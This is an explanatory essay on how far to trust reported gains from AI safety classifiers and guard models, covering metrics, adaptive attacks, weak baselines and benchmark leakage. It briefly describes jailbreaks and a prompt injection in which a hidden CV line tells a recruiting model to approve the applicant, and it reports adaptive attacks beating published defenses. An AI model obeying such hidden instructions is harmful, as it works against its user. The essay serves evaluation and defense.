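# How much to trust reported gains from new safety classifiers and defenses

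## What a safety classifier or defense is claimed to do

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a program that labels requests to an AI model, or the model's responses, as harmful or harmless, so that the operator can block or review those labeled harmful. Most guard models are language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots), usually smaller than the model they guard. They are one kind of defense, which is any measure meant to stop people from making a model misbehave. A deployed model's safeguards are all the defenses around it.

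Researchers and AI companies regularly announce that a new classifier or defense works much better than earlier ones, usually with a number to support the claim. For example, they might report that attacks that used to succeed half the time now succeed 1% of the time, or that a guard model catches 95% of harmful requests where an older one caught 80%. Such a number can be accurate and still be a poor reason to rely on the tool. Understanding why requires knowing what the defense does, what kind of attack it faces, and what the number measures.

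### Where a defense sits

Developers can build a defense into the model's training by removing dangerous material from the training data, rewarding the model for declining harmful requests, or writing their own attacks and training the model to withstand them (adversarial training). Adding instructions takes fewer resources. The operator puts text before the user's request, or around documents from outside, to specify which instructions the model should follow.

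Classifiers are separate from the model. An input classifier reads the request before the model answers, and an output classifier reads the answer before it reaches the user. A defense can also read the model's internal signals, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a comparison of detectors for malicious prompts, tests a defense of this kind, a simple statistical formula that looks for signs of an attack in the internal numbers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) adds the model's written reasoning as another point to monitor and describes how developers stack several layers so that one may work where another fails.

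Where a defense sits in a system determines who can use it and how it can be measured. A firm that rents a model over the internet can write instructions and filter inputs and outputs, but it usually cannot retrain the model or see its internal signals. Testers can count a classifier's right and wrong flags, but training produces no flags, so they have to attack the model and see how often the attack works.

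### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material a model reads, which the model then follows against its user's wishes. People confuse the two so often that Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, complained of people writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

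*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the intent of the user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model may comply because it has no firm boundary between text to obey and text merely to read. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), also separates the two attacks, classifying jailbreaks under direct prompting attacks and giving indirect prompt injection its own class.

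The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections matters when reading a claim because a classifier that detects one may miss the other. A jailbreak usually aims to produce content that is harmful on its face, while an injected instruction may be an ordinary request, such as forwarding an invoice, that is harmful only because the user never asked for it. A guard model trained to detect talk of weapons can't be expected to catch that request.

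### What the numbers count

Imagine a test with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and flags any that score above a threshold the operator chooses. The table gives made-up counts for the classifier at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, let through | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 2 | 98 |
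| 0.4 | 95 | 5 | 15 | 85 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier lets through, here 20% at the higher threshold and 5% at the lower. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 2% and 15%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) expresses both rates as conditional probabilities. Here f(x) is 1 if the classifier blocks request x and 0 if it lets x through, and y is 1 if the request is malicious and 0 if it is benign. The miss rate is Pr(f(x) = 0 | y = 1), and the false alarm rate is 1 − Pr(f(x) = 0 | y = 0). Because the miss rate is calculated only from harmful items and the false alarm rate only from harmless ones, adding ten thousand harmless requests to the test would leave the miss rate at the higher threshold at 20%.

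The two rows show the same classifier with different thresholds. A company could truthfully announce that misses had fallen by three quarters, even though the classifier itself had not improved. Overall accuracy, another popular figure, would barely change, rising from 178 right answers out of 200 (89%) to 180 (90%).

Any choice of threshold involves a judgment about how to weigh misses against false alarms. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) gives each of its guard models two thresholds. The first maximizes the sum of the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items passed. In the table, that sum is 1.78 at the higher threshold and 1.80 at the lower, so this rule would narrowly favor the lower one. The rule treats a percentage point of misses as equally bad as a percentage point of false alarms, which few operators would do. The second threshold is the lowest score that any known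 harmful item received. This eliminates misses on the known items more or less by construction, however many false alarms result, but the model may still miss harmful items that nobody has collected yet.

Some companies deliberately err toward blocking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, describes a "safety margin" in which the company sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

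A guard model doesn't have to produce a score. Many operators instruct a general-purpose language model to say whether a request is harmful, and the wording of the instruction affects how readily the model flags requests, as a threshold would. Wording can therefore change both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, and the first is close to meaningless without the second. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested four wordings with the same model on 10,054 prompts, a mix of indirect prompt injections and harmless text. The guard caught 11% of the injections with a 1.4% false alarm rate under one wording, and 93% with an 18.9% false alarm rate under another.

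Defenses other than classifiers need a different measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, judged to have succeeded. Suppose the 100 harmful requests go to a chatbot that sits behind the imaginary classifier at threshold 0.8. Twenty get past. The chatbot itself refuses 14 of those and answers 6. The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, counts 6 successes, for an attack success rate of 6%. (Judges make mistakes, and testers differ in how they total repeated tries, so this figure is softer than it looks.)

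Now suppose that without the classifier the same chatbot answers 30 of the 100. That 30% is the baseline, the result of the existing or simpler method that the new one is compared with. Here, that means using no classifier. The developer can report a miss rate of 20%, an attack success rate of 6% or an 80% cut in successful attacks (from 30 to 6), all from the same test. One product's 6% attack success rate therefore can't be compared directly with another's 20% miss rate, because they measure different things.

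All of this assumes that the 100 harmful requests stay fixed, as they do in a static test, which uses attacks written without regard to the defense. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows or learns about the defense and changes the attack to get past it. The two kinds of test can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses adaptively and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers reported attack success rates near zero for the majority. Either kind of test should have a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what resources they have. Without one, it is hard to say which attackers the 6% applies to.

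### One figure, three claims

People use a result such as catching 80 of 100 harmful requests to support three claims: that the tool scored 80% on this test, that it is better than the alternatives, and that it will protect a deployed product. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use a medical example to show how quickly the need for evidence grows as the claims get stronger.

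In a hypothetical trial, patients are randomly assigned to the standard treatment or a new one. After three years, 40% of the first group and 65% of the second are alive. The statement that more patients survived in the second group is a descriptive claim about these patients, and it is indisputable. The statement that the new treatment keeps more people alive is an inferential claim, because it also covers patients who were never in the trial. The size of the trial matters for this claim. With 20 patients in each group, the gap would be 13 survivors against 8, which luck could easily produce. The statement that the new treatment is superior is an evaluative claim, which also depends on side effects, and perhaps on cost and whether patients can get the treatment.

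A test score is a descriptive claim. It needs an honest record of the requests, tool version, threshold and judge the tester used.

The claim that a classifier or defense is "better than the alternatives" also depends on inference from a sample and on how the tools were evaluated. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* distinguishes the miss rate measured in a sample from the miss rate over all the requests that the sample represents. Buyers see only the sample rate, although they care about the overall rate. The rival tools must also have faced the same test. Chouldechova and colleagues find that published comparisons of attack success rates commonly fail this requirement, which they liken to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, a comparison no doctor would accept.

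One classifier can be better than another at catching some kinds of attack and worse at others, and a fair comparison holds their false alarm rates roughly equal. *When Benchmarks Lie* does this at one of its settings, where its own classifier has a false alarm rate of 3.7% and Llama Guard, a widely used guard model from Meta, has 3.0%. The new classifier catches more jailbreaks, by 30.6 percentage points, and more indirect prompt injections, by 25.7. But Llama Guard catches 97.4% of plainly harmful requests in conversation, which Meta trained it to detect, while the new classifier catches 64.7%. The new classifier is therefore probably the better choice for an operator whose model reads strangers' email, and Llama Guard for one who runs a chatbot for teenagers.

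A claim of protection is about the product's actual users and attackers, who took no part in any test. The medical comparison fails here because a disease does not change its course when a trial is published, whereas an attacker may. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes five steps for supporting such a claim. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, and preferably against whom; lists all the safeguards it plans to use; gathers evidence that they work; plans regular re-testing as new jailbreaks appear; and only then decides whether the case is good enough. A classifier's benchmark score is only one part of the third step, where evidence can come from static tests on existing datasets or from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a single component or all the safeguards combined.

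Careful developers limit their claims to what they tested. Anthropic wrote that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocks one specific technique, reported by outside researchers, in over 99% of cases. In the same post, Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags more harmless coding requests than before, and that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. Summarizing this result as "Fable 5 now blocks 99% of jailbreaks" would wrongly extend a test of one technique to all jailbreaks.

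### Who relies on the figures

Developers who build products on someone else's model use reported figures to choose a tool. If a figure overstates how many attacks a tool blocks, more attacks get through than the developer expects. A developer who believes that a filter stops prompt injection may also let the model send payments or read private files, and an attacker whose injection succeeds can then do the same. David C therefore advises buyers to beware of any product that is claimed to "stop" prompt injection, and to limit by design what the model can do. If a reported figure understates false alarms, the developer loses customers.

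AI companies also use such figures when they decide whether to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, lists company policies that tie release to safeguards. Amazon's policy rules out public deployment of a model that crosses certain danger thresholds unless suitable protections are in place. According to the report, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. In such cases, the safeguards are a large part of the reason for thinking the release is safe. An inflated figure can therefore lead a company to release a model that gives dangerous help to the people the safeguards were meant to stop, while a figure that is too low can lead it to hold back a useful model.

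Governments are in the weakest position, since they mostly see what companies choose to show them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that policymakers have limited information about how well different protections work and that developers vary widely in how much they share. Trusting a bad figure leaves the public exposed, and distrusting a good one may lead a government to shut down a product that people depend on. In June 2026, a dispute over one reported jailbreak ended with Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* and the model's withdrawal for every user. The company restored access at the start of July, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

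When checking a claim, it makes sense to start with what a reader can often judge from the published paper: the comparison, the data, whether the result repeats, and how the tester scored it. The strength of the attack, the false alarms and the deployed system come next, and checking them usually requires new tests or access that outsiders lack. The tester's independence comes last because it affects how much to trust the findings from all the other checks.

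## Checking the comparison for untuned or missing baselines

A reported gain is the difference between two scores. If a new classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and the baseline catches 80%, the 10-point gain may come from a better classifier or from a badly run baseline. Researchers seldom run a baseline badly in order to deceive. They know their own method well and have a strong incentive to keep tuning it, but they may install someone else's in an afternoon and accept the first score they get.

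A baseline can be weak for several reasons. Researchers may run the older tool at its default settings, use an old version because its code is easy to find, or copy an old score from an earlier paper. They may train the new classifier on thousands of examples of an attack and compare it with one trained on none, in which case the gain mostly reflects the difference in training data. This probably partly explains why Llama Guard did poorly on prompt injections in *When Benchmarks Lie*, since Meta trained it for a different task. The new classifier may also start from a larger base model, the general language model that developers train further to make a guard model.

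Some comparisons leave out simple methods altogether. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS*, reviewed 121 papers from a leading machine learning conference that proposed new prediction methods. Of these, 91% gave no result for an uninformed baseline, which is a method that just guesses, and only 55% included the best existing method. Just 3% made a formal statistical comparison. An uninformed baseline matters because on a test with 950 harmless requests and 50 harmful ones, a classifier that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

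Weak baselines also spread from paper to paper. *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2023) lists 41 design choices that can lead to false conclusions, and notes that researchers often reuse an earlier paper's experimental design without questioning its baselines. It says a fair comparison gives every method the same resources, including computing time and tuning.

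### What extra tries are worth

Tuning means trying several settings of a method and keeping the best. Some settings really are better than others, but some score well on the test only by chance, and it's easy to calculate how much chance raises the best score.

Suppose a classifier scores 80 on average, its score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, and changing its settings makes no real difference. The best of n tries then averages 80 + 2 × E(n), where E(n) is the average of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

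| Tries | E(n) | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 81.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 82.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 83.1 |
| 35 | 2.11 | 84.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 85.0 |

A team that tries ten settings of its own classifier and one setting of an equally good baseline will therefore report a gain of about 3 points on average. Its classifier will win ten times in eleven, because each of the eleven settings is equally likely to score highest and ten of them belong to the classifier. If the team tries ten settings of each, the expected gain is zero.

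Researchers can remove much of this luck by choosing the settings on one set of examples (validation data) and reporting the score on examples not used for that choice. They can also rerun the winning setting, as Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) did after searching many settings in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*. Their winning validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun. That gap is smaller than we would expect from the table for a large search, presumably because most settings were really worse and only a few were close enough for luck to decide between them.

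An untuned baseline also misses settings that would really have improved it, which can matter more than luck. The re-checks below suggest that such settings can improve a baseline by far more than a few points.

### What happened when researchers tuned the baselines

Melis and colleagues used the same automatic search to tune three language model designs: the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997, and two newer designs that had beaten it in published results. The table gives their perplexity on a standard collection of text, for models of roughly equal size. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the next word better.

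| Design | Earlier published score | Score after the same tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Design found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three models improved with tuning, and the oldest, the LSTM, went from last place to first. It also set a new record on a second dataset. But re-checks can have weaknesses too. On a third dataset, the LSTM fell slightly short of the best published result, which Melis and colleagues attributed to training their models for about a tenth as long.

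Image generators had a similar history. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network, then a popular kind of image generator. With enough tuning and restarts, most reached similar scores, and the researchers found no evidence that any consistently beat one of the original versions. The best version depended partly on how many settings the researchers tried for each, so they argued that papers should report the spread of results and not just the best one.

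Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, fared worse. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven. They then tuned a handful of simple methods, trying 35 settings of each, and found that these often beat six of the seven. On data from the review site Epinions, one neural network put the right item among its top five suggestions 42% of the time. Recommending the most popular items to everybody did so 54% of the time, but the neural network's original paper hadn't included that method. A follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

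The largest count comes from McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. They found 76 papers claiming that machine learning beat standard numerical methods at solving the equations of fluid flow and related physics. They judged that 60 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 made a fair comparison and 2 were doubtful. One common fault was comparing a quick, rough answer from the new method with a slow, precise answer from the old one, which would also run faster at lower precision. (Comparing two classifiers at different false alarm rates is much the same mistake.) McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten of the comparisons against stronger baselines, and the baseline did better in seven. One claimed thousandfold speedup shrank to sevenfold, and a claimed 24-fold speedup became a tenfold slowdown.

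The problem has persisted with newer models. An optimizer is the rule by which training adjusts the numbers inside a model, and AdamW has been the standard one for years. Papers proposing alternatives have claimed that they train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten alternatives and found that many earlier papers had compared against a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only its learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer separately, the best speedup over AdamW was 1.4 times, and it fell to about 1.1 times for their largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters. They also found that giving every optimizer the same settings is unfair, because an optimizer called Lion works best with one setting at about 0.6, while AdamW needs about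 0.1.

Another re-check, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025), re-tested models trained by reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for correct answers to math problems. It tuned the settings for each model and repeated the runs. Many of the models started from a small model that already imitated a larger one's reasoning, and most of these showed no significant gain over their starting point, including one family whose developers had reported gains of 10–15%. The exception was DeepScaleR, whose score rose from 28.7% to 37.0% on one contest and from 22.3% to 30.3% on the following year's.

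Models that began with less training did gain from reinforcement learning, but the apparent gain depends on the baseline. On a set of 500 math problems, the raw Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3%, and the best version trained with reinforcement learning scored 79.4%. The version that Qwen's own developers had trained to follow instructions scored 82.9%. So the new method was 15 points ahead or 3.5 points behind, depending on which Qwen model a paper used for comparison.

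Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found a simple way to spot such problems. They took seven popular reinforcement-learning papers and compared each paper's score for the starting model with the score in the model's official release or in a standardized test. In most cases the paper's figure was much too low. One of the papers, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that even random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, from about 49% to roughly 70%. That is only 6 points above the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured with no extra training. The evidence in *Spurious Rewards* therefore can't distinguish better reasoning from a better fit to the test format. The real gain may still differ from 6 points, because a better test setup might have raised the score after training too, and Chandak and colleagues did not re-run the trained models. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement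 Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that papers often evaluate the trained model and its baseline with different budgets.

The samples don't support using the 79% from fluid equations as the general rate at which published gains are hollow. McGreivy and Hakim covered one field, stopped searching in April 2023, and mostly re-ran highly cited papers on simpler problems. The recommender studies could test only methods whose code and data were available. Researchers also tend to re-check results in fields where they already suspect problems, and none of these re-checks covered safety classifiers. The re-checks do justify treating an unexplained baseline as a serious defect, especially when the claimed gain is large, because McGreivy and Hakim found that papers with fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements.

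### Simple rivals to safety tools

Researchers have done a similar re-check of one safety tool, the probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each signal by a weight and adds up the results. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts those signals into a long list of features, almost all of them zero at any moment, in the hope that each feature stands for a concept people can recognize. Many researchers expected probes built on these features to learn from less data and cope better with unfamiliar cases.

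In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether adding sparse autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary methods improved results on 113 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they tried five ordinary methods with ten settings each, picked the best on validation data and scored it on fresh data. They then repeated this with autoencoder probes among the options. With plenty of clean data, an autoencoder probe was picked for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score dropped slightly. Adding the probes didn't improve the average score with scarce or unbalanced data either, although the researchers had expected autoencoders to do well there.

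In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, two of the researchers, Subhash and Josh, later described how they had nearly reached the opposite conclusion. Autoencoders seemed to be winning on some very noisy datasets until the researchers picked the best method using validation data instead of test scores. In another experiment, they let the autoencoder probes read the whole text while the baseline read only the last word or word fragment. The share of tasks that the autoencoders won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, then fell to 8.7% when the researchers built a baseline that could also read the whole text. A commenter objected that the study read every task's signals from the layer of the model where the ordinary methods did best on average, which may have favored those methods. That criticism seems fair, but the effect would have to be large to give autoencoders a clear win.

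Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found the same on a task closer to the work of a guard model. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on datasets and jailbreaks that the probes had not seen in training. The linear probes were nearly perfect. Probes that used about 20 autoencoder features could fit the training examples but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team still found autoencoders useful for spotting flaws in datasets but gave basic research on them a lower priority.

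A linear probe needs access to a model's internals. For operators without that access, the obvious simple baseline for a dedicated guard model is a general-purpose language model that reads the operator's written policy and answers whether a request breaks it. This baseline needs tuning too. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a change of wording alone moved the detection rate by more than 80 points, and the false alarm rate moved with it. A new guard model that caught 80% of attacks could therefore look far better or clearly worse than the general model, depending on the wording. Testing only one wording doesn't show that the guard model beats a general one. The guard model may still be worth having because it is smaller and cheaper to run, but that is a different claim and needs cost figures.

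*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, is a good example of how to set up such a comparison. They tested whether a company could detect requests about biological weapons without running a second large model next to the first. They tried linear probes and retraining only the last layer of the large model. Their baselines were a series of smaller classifiers from the same model family, trained on the same roughly 70,000 prompts, and the large model itself, given only a written question about whether the conversation was harmful.

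The study compares all of these by compute and by how many harmful prompts they catch at false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. Retraining one layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier while using roughly 4% of the large model's inference compute, compared with about 25% for the classifier. The best low-compute probe, at around 0.1%, did about as well as a classifier using 2%. (The compute figures are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design secret.) Cunningham and colleagues point out that longer training would have made the small classifiers better, so even these baselines may be too weak. They also warn that nobody had attacked the new monitors directly. The small classifiers may also have been tuned less than the probes, whose settings came partly from preliminary experiments.

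### When the base model deserves the credit

In that study, the monitor with one retrained layer did worse than the others on data like its training data but did well on unfamiliar attacks. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because it started from a larger model. If so, a company can improve its guard model just by building it on a better base model, whatever training method it uses.

Suppose a company announces that its new guard model catches 92% of harmful requests and the old one 80%, at the same false alarm rate. The new model uses both a new training method and a newer base model. To separate their effects, the company has to fill in the rest of this table (the figures are invented).

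| | Old base model | New base model |
|---|---|---|
| Old training method | 80% | 90% |
| New training method | 83% | 92% |

Here most of the 12 points come from the new base model, and the new method adds 2 or 3. A buyer who only wants the better product may not care. But a developer who already uses the old method could gain 10 points by moving it to the new base, and a researcher would be wrong to credit the new method with all 12. The new method might also add less as base models improve, as happened with the optimizers.

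The same confusion can arise when a company reports that its latest chatbot is safer than the last one. A more capable model may score better on a safety test because it understands requests in other languages or recognizes disguised ones, even if the developers did no new safety work. Readers can check for this by comparing how safety scores and general ability rise together across models. Suppose three ordinary models score 60, 70 and 80 on a general exam and catch 70%, 78% and 86% of harmful requests when given the same policy. Each extra exam point goes with 0.8 points of detection. A guard model built on a base model that scores 85 should then catch about 90% without any special training, so if it catches 91%, the training has added about 1 point. Three models give only a rough estimate, but using it is better than crediting the safety work with the whole score.

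When a model scores higher on a safety test because it has become more capable, the added protection is real as long as it lasts. But greater capability can also make the model more useful to anyone who gets past its safeguards, so the higher score is weak evidence that overall risk has fallen.

### Running a fair comparison

Researchers should start by listing the strongest simple alternatives. For a guard model, the list normally includes the newest version of the leading rival, a general model given a written policy, and a linear probe if the internals are available. It should also include the previous version of the developer's own tool, retrained on the new base model. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) note in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that authors usually choose which competitors to include and also score them, so they should explain how they made that choice.

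In a fair comparison, every method that needs training gets the same examples and the same tuning budget, measured by the number of settings tried or by computing time. The final settings should differ wherever the methods need different ones.

The comparison has to hold the false alarm rate and the cost equal. For a two-stage tool, in which a cheap monitor passes suspicious requests to an expensive one, Cunningham and colleagues calculate the cost as C₁ + f × C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless requests that reach the second. If a probe costing 0.1 units per request passes 5% of harmless traffic to a classifier costing 100 units per request, the pair costs 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1 units. It should be compared with other tools that cost about 5 units.

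Finally, researchers should run an ablation, which means removing the parts of a new method one at a time. When Melis and colleagues did this with their tuned LSTM, removing one feature made its perplexity worse by about 5 points, while merging two of its internal controls into one changed it by 0.3, well within the noise. An ablation can also show how much a defense would help someone who already has part of it. Suppose a defense made of an added instruction and a classifier cuts the attack success rate from 30% to 5%. If the classifier alone cuts it to 6%, someone who already has the classifier would gain one percentage point by adding the instruction.

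A reader with no computing budget can still do part of this check. Following Chandak and colleagues, they can look up the score the baseline's developers reported and see whether the new paper gives a much lower one for the same test. They can also check which base model each tool uses, whether the results include a simple method, and how many settings the authors tried for each tool.

A fair comparison requires equal tuning, which can be modest. If each tool gets five tries, neither has an expected advantage from luck, but a tool that gets fifty tries has one over a tool that gets a single try. Researchers may object to full tuning because it can take a lot of computation. The comparison by Lucic and colleagues needed about 6.85 years of processing time on a single graphics chip. Simple baselines often need the least computation to tune, since fitting a linear probe takes very little compared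 with training a guard model.

Researchers can tune small versions of a large model and extrapolate the settings. Wen and colleagues searched thoroughly on models of up to about half a billion parameters and used the pattern they found to set up the 1.2-billion-parameter runs. But the extrapolated settings may not be the best ones for the large model. Semenov and colleagues, who ran a parallel comparison of optimizers, carried some settings over from smaller models, and Wen and colleagues found that considerably higher learning rates worked better. The two groups disagree about which new optimizers are best, although Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to how much text the models processed at each training step.

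If even that is impractical, authors can at least report how many tries each method had. If the new method had ten tries and the baseline had one, and scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a reader can subtract about 3 points from the gain to account for luck. There is no such formula for how much tuning would have really improved the baseline, and the AdamW case suggests that this improvement can be as large as the whole claimed gain.

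## Checking the data for selection and leakage

Even when two tools get the same tuning and no one cheats, the test items may favor one of them. A developer may report only the benchmarks on which its tool did well. The test items may resemble the tool's training items, which is called leakage. The benchmark's definition of harm may match the tool's but not the user's. The harmless items may be so easy that almost any tool passes them.

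### Reporting only the favorable benchmarks

Medical researchers using machine learning ran into this problem early. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, looked at programs that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech. Smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy, although more data should improve a program or leave it unchanged. Saidi et al. blame researchers for reusing test data during development and tending to publish only good results. Chance affects the results of small studies more. If a program's true accuracy is 75%, about a quarter of tests on 50 patients will show 80% or higher, but fewer than one in a thousand tests on 1,000 patients will. A journal that publishes only results of 80% or more will therefore publish mostly lucky small studies.

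AI companies have had similar freedom on Chatbot Arena, a leading leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests and 243 models, and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score would still land about two standard deviations above the average by chance, as with repeated tuning. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

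The choice of domain matters a great deal for guard models. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 of them on more than 100,000 items in eight domains, built from over 150 real policies and regulations. Its main measure is F1, which falls when a model misses harmful items or raises false alarms. If a model catches C harmful items, misses M and raises A false alarms, F1 = 2C / (2C + M + A), usually multiplied by 100. A classifier that catches 80 harmful items, misses 20 and raises 2 false alarms has an F1 of 160/182, or about 88 on that scale.

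Llama Guard 4 scored 83.5 on cybersecurity and 5.3 on items drawn from the EU AI Act, where it caught only 3.8% of the harmful ones. Its developer could truthfully quote either score. The next table averages the published F1 scores over different sets of domains, giving each domain equal weight. Granite Guardian comes from IBM and MD-Judge from the research group OpenSafetyLab.

| Guard model | Finance, law, education | Human resources, code, cybersecurity | Social media, general regulation, cybersecurity | All eight domains |
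|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | **83.5** | 76.1 | 76.4 | **77.9** |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 75.9 | **78.3** | 76.2 | 75.4 |
| MD-Judge 2 | 73.5 | 74.5 | **79.0** | 74.0 |

The scores in bold are the highest of all 19 models, so each of these three models is the best on some set of three domains, leading the runner-up by 2 to 6 points. Eight domains give 56 possible sets of three, so a developer who has already seen the results has many sets to choose from.

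Developers can also choose among categories of harm within a single domain. On items based on Instagram's rules, the average F1 rose from 29 for the first Llama Guard to 61 for the fourth, and the score for misinformation rose from 5 to 69. But the score for hate speech fell from 78 to 73 between the third version and the fourth. (Language models wrote the benchmark's items, and two of the researchers are affiliated with Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund the work. Other items might produce other winners.)

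### Test items that resemble training items

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines three levels of leakage. The training data may contain exact copies of test items, reworded versions of them, or different items from the same source. Randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets, which many researchers consider good practice, creates the third level of leakage.

Training on exact copies of test items can raise scores a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment that deliberately included test items in the training data. A small language model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six math and science benchmarks. The same model averaged 53.3% when trained on slightly fewer examples that included three copies of every benchmark item. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.2%,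 so the leak produced more than half the gain that came from using eighty times as much clean data.

Training on data from the same source as a test can also raise a model's score, even if the data contains no copies of the test questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test set built from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third.

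*When Benchmarks Lie* measures this effect for classifiers of malicious prompts. The study pooled 18 datasets and tested a linear probe in two ways. In the usual test, the training and test items came from the same datasets. In the stricter test, the probe was trained on all but one of the datasets and tested on the one left out. The AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one, was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one, so the probe misranked 88 pairs in a thousand instead of 4. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

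The drop also varied between datasets. Accuracy on one public collection fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, and on another only from 97.9% to 96.7%. One possible cause of these drops is that many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts. A probe can then do well by learning that text formatted like an office email is harmless, without learning anything about attacks. Max Fomin, who wrote the study, doesn't claim to have proved this. Removing the shortcuts he could identify hardly changed the AUC, and accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

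Most buyers can write new test prompts for a guard model, even if they can't retrain it without one of its datasets. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on those to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, so it was more accurate than Qwen3Guard-8B on the new prompts.

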